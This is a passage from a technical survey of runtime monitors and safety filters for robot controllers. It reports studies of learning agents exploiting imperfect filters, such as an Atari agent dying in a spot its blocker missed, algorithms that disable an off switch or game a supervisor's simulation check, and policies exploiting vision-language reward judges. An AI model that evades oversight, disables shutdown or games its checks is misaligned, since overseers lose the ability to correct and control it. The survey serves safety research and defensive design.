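Several monitors from 2026 do without a separate judge. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fit a linear formula to the activations inside π0.5, the VLA from the previous section, to estimate how much of the task remains. The training labels need no human work. At time *t* in a successful demonstration of length *T*, the share remaining is 1 − t/T. During operation, the alarm score is

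s = ẑ − (1 − t/μ),

where ẑ is the estimated share remaining and μ is the average length of a successful run. The score is positive when the robot is behind schedule.

They compared this probe with Robometer, a VLM with 4 billion parameters trained to judge progress in robot videos, and with SAFE, a small network that learns from both failed and successful runs. The table covers 600 simulated runs. AUROC is the probability that a random failure gets a higher alarm score than a random success, so guessing scores 0.5. The catch rates are for an alarm threshold that allows false alarms on 5% of successful runs.

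| Monitor | AUROC | Caught by halfway | Caught by the end | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 19% | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE (recurrent version) | 0.923 | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, as supplied | 0.779 | 8% | 33% | 550 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |

The probe's score depends partly on how long the run has lasted. In a run that lasts twice as long as usual, the expected share remaining is −1, so the score is high almost whatever the activations are. Failed runs often last until the time limit, so they are easy to identify afterwards. *RESCUE* shows how large this effect can be. In its data, a program that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers limited the comparison to the early part of each run, one monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. The halfway column is therefore more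 informative than the AUROC, and in that column the fine-tuned VLM was well ahead of the probe, although the probe has the clear advantage of needing less compute.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that, over 120 runs of six tasks on a real arm, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 and the fine-tuned Robometer 0.75, this time for judging individual moments of a run. A plain average of their six task scores gives 0.72 and 0.70, both lower than the 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, another monitor based on internal signals. The published averages may pool the runs differently, but the ranking is uncertain. On the task of pouring coffee beans without spilling them, the probe scored 0.26, far worse than guessing. Spilled beans take up little of the image, and the policy's activations may hardly change when they fall.

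Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, report a larger advantage over a VLM for a small recurrent network. They trained it on a policy's internal action signals, using runs labelled only as successes or failures. In simulation, its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes cleared, was 84%. The VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 71% and took 2.3 seconds per check, against the network's 1 millisecond. The comparison favours the network because it had trained on failures of the same policy and the VLM had not. A "failure" verdict on any single frame also marked the whole run as a failure, so the VLM's false alarms accumulated. On a real arm, the network scored between 91% and 97%, including on tasks it had not trained on. Park and colleagues set the alarm thresholds to allow false alarms on 15% to 25% of successful runs, a rate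 few operators would accept.

Collecting failed runs can be expensive or dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't need them. It combines two signals. One measures how far the policy's last-layer features are from those in its training data. The other measures how much each new plan disagrees with the last one, using only the plans the policy already produces. The researchers tested the monitor on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each policy.

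Neither signal was best in both tests. Each was scored on a scale that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. With the policy π0.5 on a block task, plan disagreement scored 0.95, feature distance scored 0.73, and raising an alarm when either signal fired scored 0.81. With the policy X-VLA on a drawer task, plan disagreement scored 0.83, feature distance scored 0.90, and the combination scored 0.91. Combining the signals is safer when a designer doesn't know which failures to expect, but it can do worse than the better signal alone.

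STAC, the statistical check in Sentinel, doesn't transfer reliably to these newer policies. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.48 for STAC on π0.5, slightly worse than guessing. Seligmann and colleagues found that it scored 0.98 for X-VLA on a task with cups but 0.18 on the drawer task. A designer would have to test any such monitor on the controller it is meant to protect.

### Whether it pays to act on an alarm

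A correct alarm is useless if the robot can no longer recover, and a false alarm interrupts work that was going well. *RESCUE* measures both effects in simulation. The software runs a policy normally and saves the complete state of the robot, its surroundings and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. It then restores each saved state and continues from it 4 to 16 times, with small random disturbances. In some continuations the policy carries on, and in others the arm first follows a fixed recovery script in which it freezes, puts down anything it may be holding and backs away. A saved state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success is at least 50%.

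One policy failed 66 times on a set of household tasks with altered conditions. Only 14 of these failures contained a recoverable state if the policy carried on, compared with 34 with the recovery script as an option. The last recoverable state typically came at step 64 of 220, so an alarm in the second half of a run was usually too late. But for a version of the policy with heavy disturbances, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 of 87 to 41.

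The researchers also calculated whether it pays to stop the robot and start again. A reset costs 1 unit, and the running time of a typical successful attempt costs 0.1. Stopping a doomed run early saves time, while stopping a good run wastes a reset and a fresh attempt. The two balance at a false-alarm rate of

f* = [p / (1 − p)] · d · c · (T − t) / (Δ + C).

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures caught, *c* the cost of one step, *T* the length of a failed run and *t* the average step at which a correct alarm occurs. C is the average cost of completing a task with no monitor. Δ is the cost of a needless reset, minus the running time it cuts short.

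For a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper stops moving, p = 0.137, d = 0.879, c = 0.00103, T = 220, t = 133, Δ = 0.944 and C = 0.297. With these values, the formula gives a maximum false-alarm rate of 1.0%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so it raised the average cost of a completed task from about 0.30 to 0.38 units. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would raise the cost if it gave false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, depending on the policy and the timing of the false alarms.

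The real monitors scored favourably on the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons favoured using a monitor over never intervening. Triggering the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no clear saving for either of the two strong policies. One monitor did save 0.04 units per task when the policy was weakened enough to fail in 34% of runs.

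These results assume that a failure wastes only time. Every failed run in the data ended at the time limit, and the formula doesn't count damage. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm came in time to prevent it. With that damage added to both the savings and C, the break-even false-alarm rate for the same monitor rises from 1% to about 11%, and acting on its alarms becomes worthwhile. The finding is therefore a strong warning about monitors that detect unfinished tasks but a much weaker one about monitors that prevent accidents, although it is uncertain whether their alarms would come in time.

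A false alarm is less disruptive if the robot can respond without stopping. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict what the robot's cameras should record if the planned actions work. If the real images differ too much from the prediction, the policy rewrites the remaining actions in its current batch while the robot keeps moving. With a threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the monitor caught 77.9% of failures in time, compared with 48.6% for a version that wasn't given the planned actions.

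In simulated kitchens, the full system completed 36.1% of tasks, compared with 27.6% for a policy that replanned at fixed intervals and made about as many calls. Better timing of the calls accounts for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point difference. The rest comes from how the system rewrites actions and from its memory of earlier steps. Acting on alarms probably helped because a false alarm here triggers one extra planning call instead of a reset.

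### Choosing among predicted outcomes

*From Foresight to Forethought* presents FOREWARN, which compares the predicted outcomes of several plans before the robot moves. The researchers tested it on a real arm whose tasks were to pick up a cup, pick up a bag of crisps and move a fork into a bowl. Software groups 100 plans from the imitation policy into six distinct ones. A fine-tuned VLM with 11 billion parameters describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle", then picks the plan that best fits the instruction.

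The researchers then changed the instructions so that the preferred behaviour changed too. For example, the new instruction for the cup warned that its handle was covered in oil. These are average success rates over the three tasks:

| Method | Original instruction | Changed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 20% | 40% |
| FOREWARN | 73% | 70% |
| Classifier using the same predictions | 73% | 10% |
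| VLM without the world model | 27% | 33% |

With the original instructions, a small classifier that used no language did as well as the language model. The language model helped only when the criterion for success changed, because the classifier kept choosing by the old one. This is some of the best evidence on real hardware for using a language model at runtime, but the samples are small. The error bars are consistent with ten trials per task and instruction, so a result of 80% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

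The language model also needed fine-tuning on several hundred recorded runs per task, with descriptions written by hand. FOREWARN's fine-tuned model described 82% of outcomes correctly. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, described 35% correctly from predicted images and only 52% from images of what really happened.

Each choice takes 3.7 seconds and a plan lasts about 4.3 seconds, so an arm that waited for every choice would stand still almost half the time. Training also often narrows a reinforcement learning controller's behaviour until it nearly always picks the same action. Six samples from such a controller might be six copies of one plan, and the language model would then have nothing to choose between.

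### A guardrail that steers

Stopping is a poor response for a car that is about to hit something. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train a guardrail called ReGuard that supplies a replacement action. ReGuard is a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the reachability value described in the section on proofs. This training produces both the monitor and the fallback. If the value of a proposed action is too low, ReGuard substitutes the action with the highest value.

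In their main test, a simulated car must steer between obstacles. The models receive a text description of the scene, including distances and angles, and choose to steer left, steer right or go straight. In this comparison, each system steered the car by itself the whole way.

| System | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
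| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

A small model trained on consequences did far better than large ones that relied on general knowledge. As a monitor, GPT-5 rejected 94% of the actions after which the car could still have stayed safe. Newer models with more time to reason would probably do better, but the delay would be longer. ReGuard, however, flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback failed, so it overestimates how well the fallback can rescue the car.

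Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter on three language-model drivers, and it produced the highest success rate with all three. They compared it with a monitor that checks only whether the next action would cause a crash and, if so, stops the simulation. That monitor had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation ended before the car could hit anything. The car reached its goal no more often than without a filter. Pairing the monitor with a good recovery policy barely helped, because a crash was often unavoidable by the time the monitor raised an alarm. The one-step check in the straight-track example failed for the same reason.

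This method should carry over well to reinforcement learning controllers, since ReGuard needs no access to the controller's internals. But it learned to apply one fixed definition of safety, using a simulator that detected every collision. Adding a new rule stated in words, which is the main attraction of using a language model, would require new training.

### When the filter blocks the way out

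A filter can also make things worse by refusing every action. The warehouse robot from the section on proofs was 1 m from a ladder when it received a rule to stay 2 m away. Reversing for one step would leave it 1.15 m from the ladder, which still breaks the rule. A filter that allows only actions with a safe result therefore refuses reversing and every other action, and the robot stays 1 m from the ladder.

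*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on a simulated power grid that starts with overloaded lines. A language model proposes actions, and a simulator tests each one before it takes effect. After a refusal, the model can propose another action, up to three times per step. In 21 runs, the researchers compared several conditions for accepting an action.

| Condition for accepting an action | Runs that recovered |
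|---|---|
| None, every action passes | 1 of 21 |
| No line is overloaded afterwards | 0 of 21 |
| The total overload does not rise, or rises only slightly | 9 of 21 at best |
| No new line is overloaded | 20 of 21 |
| No new line is overloaded, and no overloaded line gets noticeably worse | 21 of 21 |

The strictest filter was bound to fail, because Zhou and colleagues picked situations that take several actions to fix. The result for total overload is more surprising. An action can lower the total and still lead to a dead end or seriously worsen the overload on one line. If two lines with overloads of 10 each change to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line's overload nearly doubles. The last condition in the table rules out that change. But it allows each overload to grow by 5% per step, so an overload could still grow by almost half over the eight steps of a run.

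The refusals also helped the language model find a solution, since it recovered only once when no action was refused. A reinforcement learning controller may not benefit, because one with a fixed response to each state will propose the refused action again if the state hasn't changed. The filter would then need access to the controller's second and third choices.

Control barrier filters can avoid the trap by design. In the version from the section on proofs, with α(h) = h, a robot at h = −0.5 m may take any action that raises h by at least 0.5 m/s, as long as its motors can deliver it. A language model asked "is this action safe?" has no such rule, and beside the ladder it could reasonably answer "no" to every action, including reversing. It would be better to ask whether the action leaves the robot safer than it is now, though none of these trials tests that wording. Even a rule that requires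 steady progress can block the only way out, for example if the robot has to pass closer to one hazard to get away from another.

The designer therefore needs a plan for when the filter rejects every action. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) propose a fixed sequence of responses. The robot first brakes. If that doesn't work, it returns to the last state in which the filter allowed some action, then searches a larger set of candidate plans, and finally calls a person. They recommend reporting how often the robot reaches each stage alongside its collision rate, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping all the time.

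## Controllers that learn to exploit the filter

A reinforcement learning controller that trains behind a filter tries many actions, and the filter misses some unsafe ones. If one of those earns extra reward, training makes the controller take it more often, so an unsafe action that was rare at the start can become normal behaviour. In most robot trials so far, the controller had finished learning before anyone switched the filter on, so the filter's mistakes didn't change what the controller tried next.

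### A blocker trained on human vetoes

The clearest demonstration that a controller can learn to exploit its filter predates language-model filters. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari games while a person watched every frame. The researchers defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A player can avoid each of these by acting differently just beforehand, so the person didn't need to be good at the games.

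When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the normal reward. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, the blocker, to reproduce the person's decisions from the screen image and the proposed action. They set its threshold to avoid misses, accepting extra false alarms. The blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

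Agents without a blocker caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with one caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents absent from its training data, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But that zone is a single strip of the screen, so the rule is about the easiest an image classifier could learn.

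### A way of dying that the blocker missed

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the harder second level. The game therefore rewards dying, which the blocker was supposed to prevent.

Deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no filter. Videos showed that the blocker still stopped the usual way of dying, but the agent had found another one. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the classifier failed because this position looks so different from other positions.

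The agent needed no knowledge of the classifier to do this. It explored at random, some deaths got past the blocker, and those that increased its reward became more likely. The blocker would have passed a safety test that ended at 15 million frames.

The researchers then searched the blocker's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without a filter. Even at this lower rate, the warehouse robot, with ten checks a second, would have 3.6 accidents an hour. The agent might also have found other exploits with more training.

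In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again after a veto. The blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous, even if every action was fatal, so that the agent was never stuck. This may have contributed to the remaining deaths.

### Attempts that continue behind a perfect filter

The Pong agent occasionally kept attempting catastrophes, even though the blocker prevented all of them and the agent was penalized for each attempt. After mastering the game, it still made about one attempt per 100 episodes. While the network was learning, the agent made 0.012 attempts per episode if it sampled actions from its probabilities, and 0.079 if it always took the most probable action. With learning switched off, these rates fell to 0.003 and zero, respectively.

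Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on other data makes a neural network lose something it learned earlier. Once the agent rarely approaches the forbidden zone, its new training data contains few examples of the penalty. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30%.

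A comparison agent received penalties but no vetoes after the period of human oversight. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule, yet the agent's catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero. Training with penalties therefore does not replace a filter at runtime. An agent that keeps attempting catastrophic actions also gives a fallible filter more chances to fail. If a filter missed 5% of the Pong agent's attempts, a catastrophe would occur about once in 1,700 episodes.

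### Modified-action decision processes

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the environment executes whatever action the policy selects. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops this assumption. Its modified-action Markov decision process extends the usual tuple with P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment executes action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Without a filter, P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s).

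Suppose the warehouse robot's policy gives probability 0.6 to driving on, 0.3 to turning left and 0.1 to stopping. If a filter removes "drive on" and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1, P_A is 0 for driving on, 0.75 for turning left and 0.25 for stopping. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the definition also covers a supervisor who tests the controller in simulation before letting it act.

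Langlois and Everitt identify two incentives to avoid having actions modified. A learning algorithm has an *adversarial state incentive* if it favours policies that reach states with less oversight, such as an aisle without cameras. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it favours policies that themselves pass the check, for example by selecting actions that don't trigger a veto. The Road Runner agent's behaviour resembles what a state incentive would produce, since it went to a part of the screen where the blocker failed.

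### Why some learners ignore the filter

Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state s′. In Langlois and Everitt's version, *a* is the action that the environment executed. If the robot proposes to drive on and the filter brakes instead, the learner updates its estimate for braking, so the veto never lowers its estimate for driving on. The maximum also includes actions that the filter would block, so the learner values each state as if there were no filter. By its own estimates, it gains nothing from avoiding oversight.

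The proof that Q-learning converges to these values requires the environment to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A filter that always blocks an unsafe action breaks this condition. The learner's estimate for that action stays at its starting value, which the programmer chose arbitrarily. The theorem therefore covers only filters that continue to let every action through occasionally, and a safety filter that did this would allow occasional accidents.

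Methods that maximise reward directly, by contrast, have both incentives. An evolution strategy, for example, runs many policies behind the filter, adds up the reward of each and continues with variations on the best. If one policy gets more reward because the filter doesn't react to it, the method keeps that policy.

A third algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum. *Virtual Sarsa* samples that action from the policy and, like Q-learning, ignores the filter. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that the environment executed, so it accounts for future vetoes but not for a veto of the present action. It therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

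### A supervisor that checks in simulation

Langlois and Everitt demonstrate the difference with an agent that chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality and gets its choice 90% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. The agent can instead exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting earns −3.

If the agent reaches reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation and forces the agent to abort if the policy exploits the flaw there. Each algorithm trained in 100 runs of 10 million steps and reached the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules.

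| Algorithm | Preferred place | In simulation | Proposed in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, forced to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, forced to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, forced to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. The evolution strategy beats this by giving up 1 point in simulation to gain 1 point in reality, where it spends far more time. Its policy passes the supervisor's test because the test only covers its behavior in simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their failed attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

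In another test, a supervisor may use an off switch to stop the agent unless the agent disables the switch first. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, although Virtual Sarsa was unstable in some runs, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. But ignoring overrides has a drawback. In a third test, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward and then makes most of the agent's later actions random. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it. A robot that learned as they do might ignore damage to its own steering.

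This line of research began with *safe interruptibility*. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates Orseau and Armstrong's formal definition, which requires an agent trained with interruptions to learn a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped permanently. *AI Safety Gridworlds* explains that Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions because it is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about the policy it follows and is still indifferent to interruptions.

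### What the proofs leave open for deep learning

Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. Modern controllers use neural networks, which generalise between states, and many learn with policy gradients, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions. The traffic-light controller in *iLLM-TSC*, for example, learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Langlois and Everitt tested an older and simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in an environment that favours the actions the policy makes unlikely. REINFORCE behaved differently from all four other algorithms and earned the lowest reward. Langlois and Everitt leave an explanation to future work.

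There is still good reason to expect PPO to exploit a fallible filter. As the section on proofs explained, a controller behind a fixed filter in effect learns in a slightly different environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines φ(s, a) as the action executed when the controller proposes *a* in state *s*, so the next state follows P(· | s, φ(s, a)) and the reward is r(s, φ(s, a)). The paper assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, so the controller cannot discover unsafe actions that get through. But the same construction works for any fixed filter that depends only on the state and the proposed action. If that filter lets some unsafe actions through, the best policy in the filtered environment may use them, and a better learner is more likely to find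 that policy.

The Road Runner result supports this, since that agent learned with A3C, a deep policy-gradient method. One agent in one game doesn't show how often such exploits occur or how much training they take.

### Policies that exploit vision-language rewards

Most of the recent evidence comes from vision-language models that provide the reward instead of filtering the actions. When such a model scores a failure as a success, the error is equivalent to a filter allowing an action it should block. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's judgments of success as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

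The errors can be obvious. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to an episode that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of clearly placed on it. The paper's own reward model, also called RoboReward, makes similar errors. In real-robot training described in *Robometer* (2026), it correctly identified 6 successes and reported 45 false ones, often when the arm had moved the wrong object. In a task with corn and a pot, it often gave full marks when the corn landed near the pot. After training, the arm often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

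False positives also seem to do more damage than false negatives. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports game experiments in which agents that received some false-positive rewards for following instructions learned more slowly than agents that received no such rewards at all.

Robometer, the progress judge from the section on robot trials, had no false positives in its developers' comparison with RoboReward. But *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a task on which a policy learns to exploit Robometer during training. A simulated arm must open the middle of several drawers. In a wrong-object failure, the arm fails the task and opens the upper drawer further. The study used PPO to fine-tune an imitation policy with different reward signals.

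| Reward signal | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| RoboReward | 23% | 26% |
| True task completion | 31% | 16% |

In tests on a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials. Training with the true completion signal raised them to 10.0%. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this difference and approved the training with Robometer.

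Robometer also passes a conventional accuracy test. It scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this falls to 54% when the failure involves the wrong object. The overall figure hides this weakness because in most of the test's failures the arm achieves very little, which makes them easy to tell from successes.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard formula. If training maximises the reward but penalises departures from the starting policy π₀, the best new policy gives each run τ the probability

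π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where a smaller β allows larger departures. For small changes, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Both successes and wrong-object failures were well above average, so both increased at the expense of failures in which little happened. The judge doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen.

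In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict correctly, in advance, which of three arrangements would lead to more stacking of the decoy. In that arrangement the rate rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it fell to zero.

### How far the reward evidence transfers to filters

When a reward model wrongly approves an action, the controller receives reward for it, whereas a filter that makes the same mistake only allows the action. Training therefore favors exploiting the filter only if the missed action earns more task reward, as dying did in Road Runner. For example, if the filter fails to block a route that carries a cup over a laptop, training favors that route only if it is faster than the alternatives.

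If the controller loses reward for each veto, the filter's verdict becomes part of the reward, and the two cases become much more alike. Some systems use the same verdict for both purposes. In Robometer's training recipe, an episode ends as a success when the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On the drawer task, this test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of true successes.

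Other differences limit the comparison. Like the models in the eleven-model test, the reward models judge what has already happened, not a proposed action. Their false positives are errors about whether a task is complete, not whether an action is dangerous. The mechanism should carry over to filters, but the published rates don't. An accuracy test on a fixed set of images can't establish the rates for filters, because training the controller changes which images the filter receives.

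### Frozen and selected controllers

A controller that finished learning before anyone added the filter can't learn to trigger the filter's recognition errors more often. It can still get an unsafe action past the filter by repeating it, if the language model's answers vary at random. Suppose the model misses a certain unsafe action 5% of the time. A controller that proposes this action 20 times in a row, which takes the warehouse robot 2 seconds, has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. The filter can prevent this by keeping its first verdict until the scene changes.

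Freezing a controller can also limit its performance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared learners in environments with flawed rewards. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws, but in the continuous-control tasks a policy frozen after initial training did substantially worse than one that learned from the true reward. Once engineers fine-tune a frozen controller on data collected behind the filter, it can start learning the filter's gaps.

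Choosing controllers by their scores behind a filter can favor unsafe habits that the filter misses, even if no controller was trained with the filter in place. Suppose engineers train 50 controllers, test them all behind the same filter and keep the one with the highest score. Each has an independent 3% chance of having picked up an unsafe habit that the filter misses and that raises its score above those of all controllers without the habit. The controller they keep has the habit with probability 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, compared with 3% for a controller chosen at random.

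Luo and colleagues tested a similar setup. They froze the robot policy and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that led the policy to different motions. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 training runs. In both runs that used the drawer task, Robometer and the GRPO optimiser, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences and the success rate fell.

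Selection can also help when the judge is good at making the relevant distinction. In one *Robometer* test, the model ranked six predicted futures before each batch of actions, and success at putting ice cream on the correct plate rose from 20% to 70% over ten trials. A designer who selects by a judge's score needs a separate measure of the winner's safety.

### Recording the proposed or the executed action

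One remedy is to choose whether the learner records the action it proposed or the one executed after filtering. A Q-learning controller that records the executed action has no incentive to avoid vetoes, but it also doesn't learn to propose safer actions. Recording the proposed action makes the filter part of the environment, so the controller can learn which actions the filter blocks and which unsafe ones it misses.

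*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes both options for off-policy algorithms and warns that an agent trained behind a filter may come to depend on it. According to the paper, this dependence is acceptable if the filter also runs in operation. That is less safe to assume when the filter is a language model reached over a network, especially if it fails open. The motorway learner that came to depend on GPT-4o's interventions crashed in more than half of its tests without them.

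Engineers don't have the same choice with PPO. Its update compares how likely the new and old policies are to choose each recorded action, which assumes that the old policy chose it. If engineers record the filter's replacement instead, the calculation is invalid unless they make further changes. In practice, they usually record the action the policy proposed, so the policy learns the filter's effects.

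### Penalties for vetoed actions

If a filter caps the robot's speed at 0.5 m/s near people, proposals of 0.6 and 1.5 m/s lead to the same motion and the same reward. The controller then has no reason to prefer the milder violation. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. The usual remedy is to subtract

w · ‖u − u_safe‖²

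from the reward, where *u* is the proposal, u_safe the corrected action and *w* a weight. With w = 1, the penalties for the two speeds are 0.01 and 1.0, so the controller learns to move toward the limit.

Such penalties improved performance in most of the study's tests on four simulated tasks. However, large penalty weights could make performance much worse on a pendulum task, and the penalties slightly hurt one of the two learning algorithms on a navigation task. The study's analysis also leaves out PPO. The filters in these tests enforced formally defined safe sets, so every correction was justified. A language model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" gives no distance for calculating a proportional penalty, and some of its vetoes are false alarms.

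A penalty for vetoes punishes only the unsafe actions that the filter detects. The warehouse robot's short cut round a blind corner is worth 0.04 points per trip after subtracting the average loss from collisions. Suppose the filter vetoes the usual version of the short cut on 95% of trips, but vetoes a version that hugs the shelves on only 2%. After a veto, the robot takes the normal route, worth 0 points. With a penalty of 1 point per veto, the usual version averages about −0.95 points per trip and the shelf-hugging version about +0.02, so the robot still scores more by hugging the shelves than by taking the normal route.

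A penalty of 3 points would bring the hidden version down to about −0.02. But if the filter also raises a false alarm on 5% of normal trips, the normal route now averages −0.15, so the hidden short cut is still the better choice. In general, if *g* is the gain from the short cut, *c* its veto rate, *f* the false-alarm rate on the normal route and *p* the penalty, the penalty deters the short cut only if

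p(c − f) > (1 − c)g.

If the filter vetoes the normal route as often as the hidden short cut, no penalty is large enough.

### Logging attempts and retraining the judge

A log of every proposal, verdict and executed action takes little effort to keep and reveals attempts that never caused harm. However, the number of vetoes can fall either because the controller has learned to behave safely or because it has found actions that the filter misses. Engineers need a separate count of accidents or near misses to tell which has happened.

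The task score also helps distinguish an exploit from ordinary misses. An exploit is more likely if accidents and the score rise together. Before the Road Runner exploit appeared, the death rate spiked several times while the score fell, which suggests ordinary misses. The game reported every death, but a warehouse would need something like a contact sensor or a separate camera to detect accidents, and spilled oil on the floor might not register on either.

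Once engineers find an exploit, they can label examples of it and retrain the judge, but the examples become harder to collect as the controller improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t · ρ · N,

where *t* is the time to label one observation, ρ the number of observations per catastrophic one, and *N* the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 gives about 4.4 hours. After the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

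A penalty can also keep useful examples out of the data. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to its first vetoes by staying to the left of the leftmost barrier, so it almost never tried to shoot the other two. The researchers estimated that labelling would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right to avoid this. Engineers could similarly start some of the warehouse robot's simulated runs beside ladders and blind corners.

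Engineers can change a language model's prompt or threshold without retraining it. Gumbsch and colleagues had a second model rewrite the prompt until it worked well on three expert demonstrations. In one task, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the model now missed 31.2% of true successes. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the new prompt led to a success rate about 20% higher than the original after around 100 episodes. *VLAW* (2026) counted an episode as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which also reduced false positives substantially in a check of 40 episodes.

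The equivalent change to a filter would be to require more confidence before it labels an action "safe", which would cause more false alarms. Expert demonstrations also don't contain the strange behaviour that a learner discovers later, so a prompt with no false positives on three demonstrations could still accept robot behaviour equivalent to waiting in the top right corner.

### Checks that training does not optimise

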